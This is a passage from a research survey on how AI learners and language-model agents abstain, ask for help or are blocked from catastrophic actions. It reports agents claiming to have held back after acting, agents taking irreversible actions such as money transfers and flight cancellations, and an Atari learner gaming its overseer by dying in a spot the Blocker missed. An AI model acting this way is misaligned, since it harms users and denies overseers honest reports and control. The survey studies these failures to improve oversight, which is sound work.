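$$(\ell+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\ln(|S||A|+1),$$

where ℓ is the largest number of steps that the learner may have to wait for the damage. For 100 states, 4 actions, ρ = 0.1 and ℓ = 5, this is about 144,000 trials. Each damaging trial adds a new pair to the list, so at most 400 of these trials can cause damage.

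The theorem lets the learner try any pair on every trial, as if someone could place the car anywhere on the ice and repair it after each crash. That is easy in a simulator, but it assumes that all harm can be repaired. The learner also treats each pair separately, so the limit grows with the number of states and is infinite for a continuous scale.

Castellano and colleagues simulated a robot that had to cross a room without hitting the walls or an obstacle. A robot with a completed list reached the goal in all 100 trial runs at each stage they measured, while an ordinary learner reached it in only 49 of 100 after 50,000 episodes of training. But learning the list had already taken two million episodes, any of which could have ended in a collision.

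## Do current AI systems stop or ask for help when they should?

Abstaining and asking for help protect a learner only if it can tell when to do them. In a research agenda on AI safety, Plaut separates the problem of detecting that a situation is unfamiliar or uncertain from the problem of acting cautiously afterward. In experiments, current AI systems often fail at both. Most of these experiments report a success rate or an average score, which gives little evidence of how many catastrophes a system would cause over a long run.

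### A human veto in Atari games

In an early experiment that counted catastrophes, *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a reinforcement learner could master a video game without causing a single one. They treated one event in each of three Atari games as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

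For the first four and a half hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any catastrophic action the learner tried to take with a safe one. The learner also received a penalty for each attempt. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's vetoes. It oversaw the learner at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

With oversight, there were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, compared with more than 10,000 in each game without it. A small risk could remain, as with any failure-free test. In Road Runner, oversight lowered the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which still means about 100 deaths in a million frames.

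Road Runner was harder, partly because the deaths were more varied and partly because the learner could gain points by dying. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. This position looked different from the others, which is presumably why the Blocker missed the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

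This failure is relevant to the assumption about where inputs come from. The Blocker learned from situations that arose while the human was watching, but then had to judge situations that the learner found by searching for higher rewards, so the learner was in effect an adversary. The Blocker also lacked the cautious learner's rule of accepting only what is certainly safe, so it could let an unfamiliar danger through. Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the human back when the learner approaches an unfamiliar region, but they note that a method for deciding when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

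The human's task was also unusually easy. All three catastrophes could be avoided at the last moment, so the human only had to notice when one was about to happen. In many real situations, the decision that makes a catastrophe unavoidable comes much earlier.

Learners did worse when they received large penalties for catastrophes but nobody blocked their actions. They never stopped causing catastrophes. Even after one learner had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. Further training probably made the learner forget the earlier penalties.

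Training the Blocker takes more human time when the learner attempts catastrophes less often. The time required is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and the number of attempts the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. If a learner that already avoids catastrophes attempted one only once in 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days.

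Later work on robots tries to reduce this burden. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method that uses novelty and risk to decide when a human should step in. The paper's own method gives that decision to a second agent that learns alongside the robot, but a human stays ready to take over.

### Choosing when to hand over to an expert

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent asks for help when it should. It covers 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot manipulation. A novice agent that has mastered one set of tasks faces unfamiliar ones, without having practiced with the expert who can help it. At each step, it can either act or let the expert act for it, which incurs a penalty.

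The researchers compared 23 methods, and none came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. To estimate the best possible performance, they trained a policy on the test tasks with the expert present. Generating the candidate policies with this kind of training improved results substantially in 10 environments. The ordinary methods fell short mainly because they were limited to simple rules, such as handing control to the expert whenever the novice's confidence drops below a threshold.

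The benchmark is also relevant to the need for a distance that tracks danger. One method, Deep SVDD, learns a representation in which familiar states lie close together, and hands control to the expert when a new state lies too far from them. Simpler measures based on the novice's confidence significantly outperformed it in 10 environments. Even calling the expert at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

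That last result depends on the scoring. YRC-Bench measures average reward minus a penalty for help, over a range of penalties. Asking for help at random can score well if a mistake loses only a few points. But if one step in a thousand is fatal without the expert, a novice that asks for help on a random half of its steps will face about half of the fatal ones alone. In addition, the benchmark's experts were computer programs, which may be more consistent than people.

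### Does a language model know when it is wrong?

A language model assigns a probability to each word or symbol it might produce next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can measure its confidence. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that, for example, 90 percent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct. A calibrated model that answered only when its confidence was above 1 − ε would be wrong with probability at most ε.

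Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five sets of questions. Most were overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated. But the probabilities they assigned to their answers helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 86 percent of the time. This measure is called the AUROC, and 50 percent is chance level. More accurate models generally had higher AUROCs.

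The researchers then made each model abstain when its confidence fell below a threshold, which they chose using only 20 labeled questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and an abstention earned 0. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2.

This average score falls well short of the KWIK requirement that every answer be accurate. With an AUROC below 100 percent, a threshold high enough to remove every wrong answer also removes some correct ones. To meet the requirement, the threshold would also have to work on questions unlike those used to choose it.

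These models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones are also overconfident when they predict whether they will succeed at longer tasks.

- *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 programming tasks. For the tasks that the agents failed, 62 percent of the predictions had put the chance of success at 0.7 or higher. Before starting, Gemini gave itself an average chance of 99 percent.
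- *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks. The gap between predicted and actual success ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 on one benchmark to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on a harder one.
- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open mathematical problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving. It was highly overconfident, but its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714.

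*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that each successive Claude model tested was less overconfident on programming tasks than the one before, although every model was still overconfident. For now, a designer can use a model's confidence to decide which cases a human should check first, but not to set an upper limit on the risk.

### Telling agents that they may quit

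An agent may notice that it is uncertain and still carry on. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions can change this. They gave 12 language models 144 risky tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Each request was harmless in intent but left out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

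Some agents had no explicit option to quit, some were allowed to quit at any time, and others were explicitly told to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. In the Bitcoin task, an agent that was allowed to quit noticed the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address anyway. An agent that was explicitly told to quit in unsafe or unclear cases stopped and asked which address to use.

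Safety and helpfulness each had a score from 0 to 3. Permission alone raised average safety by 0.17, while explicit orders raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Safety, no quit option | Safety, ordered to quit | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
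| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

An average safety score can hide catastrophes. Claude 4 Sonnet could average 2.22 by being perfectly safe on about 107 tasks and getting the worst possible score on the other 37. The results also depend on the judgment of a language model, which simulated the tools and assigned the scores.

The small loss of helpfulness may not carry over to ordinary work. All 144 tasks gave the agent a reason to be careful, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon a safe task.

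### Can agents tell when to act and when to stop?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents both act and abstain when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical except that the second has one detail that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or contradictory records. An agent passes only if it completes the first task and declines the second or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act averages at most 25 percent.

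Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 percent. On average, the models acted correctly on 81 percent of the tasks they should have done, but abstained correctly on only 59 percent of those they should have declined. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at abstaining (79 percent) than at acting (77 percent).

On the tasks that called for abstaining, the runs of all 17 models divided as follows:

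| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Declined or asked for clarification | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action, but did not explain that it was declining | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last row covers 115 runs. These failures are the most dangerous because the user believes nothing has happened. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only a lack of money in the simulated account stopped them. Seven canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

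Among tasks where the problem emerged during the work, the warning had already appeared in a tool's output in 74 percent of the failures, so missing information does not explain most of them. The agents were also no more cautious when an action would change something. They refused 63 percent of the tasks that involved such actions and 62 percent of those that only asked for information. A learner that must avoid irreversible errors needs to be more cautious with tasks that involve such actions.

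Liu and colleagues measured rates on a fixed set of tests and ran each model only once per task. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Abstaining is also safe only if the agent does it early enough, as the canceled flights show. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, often mentioned that a second record matched the user's request, but only after irreversibly canceling the first. In one condition, this happened in 63 percent of the runs in which it acted.

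### Do agents ask the right questions?

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five important pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent discovers most of these gaps only after it starts work, and it can't complete the task without resolving all of them. It can ask a simulated human, which answers only questions about a real gap.

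With complete information, the four models tested solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks and 67 to 85 percent of the programming tasks. When they had to decide for themselves when to ask, the best results dropped to roughly 40 percent on the database tasks and roughly 10 percent on the programming tasks.

One reason is that an agent has more chances to miss a gap when a task has several. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks. If an agent has a 61 percent chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, it will find all four gaps in a task only about 14 percent of the time.

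Different models failed at different stages. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45 percent of one class of failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Better detection alone would therefore not have prevented all of these failures.

Training seems to improve how models ask for help. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward for each useful question and a penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one. After training, it found more gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks it had not seen before. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

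These results are more encouraging about usefulness than about safety. The benchmark counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, but one failure can be enough to cause a catastrophe. The simulated human is also always available and consistent, as the theory requires of a mentor.

### Blocking irreversible actions from outside

A designer can also add a check that does not rely on the agent's own judgment. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. In one test, the software around the agent blocked destructive actions, such as deleting verified work, until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed the request a second time.

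With GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, this gate reduced harmful corrections by about 72 percent. It protects the work even when the agent wrongly admits to a mistake, so it doesn't require the agent to recognize its own error.
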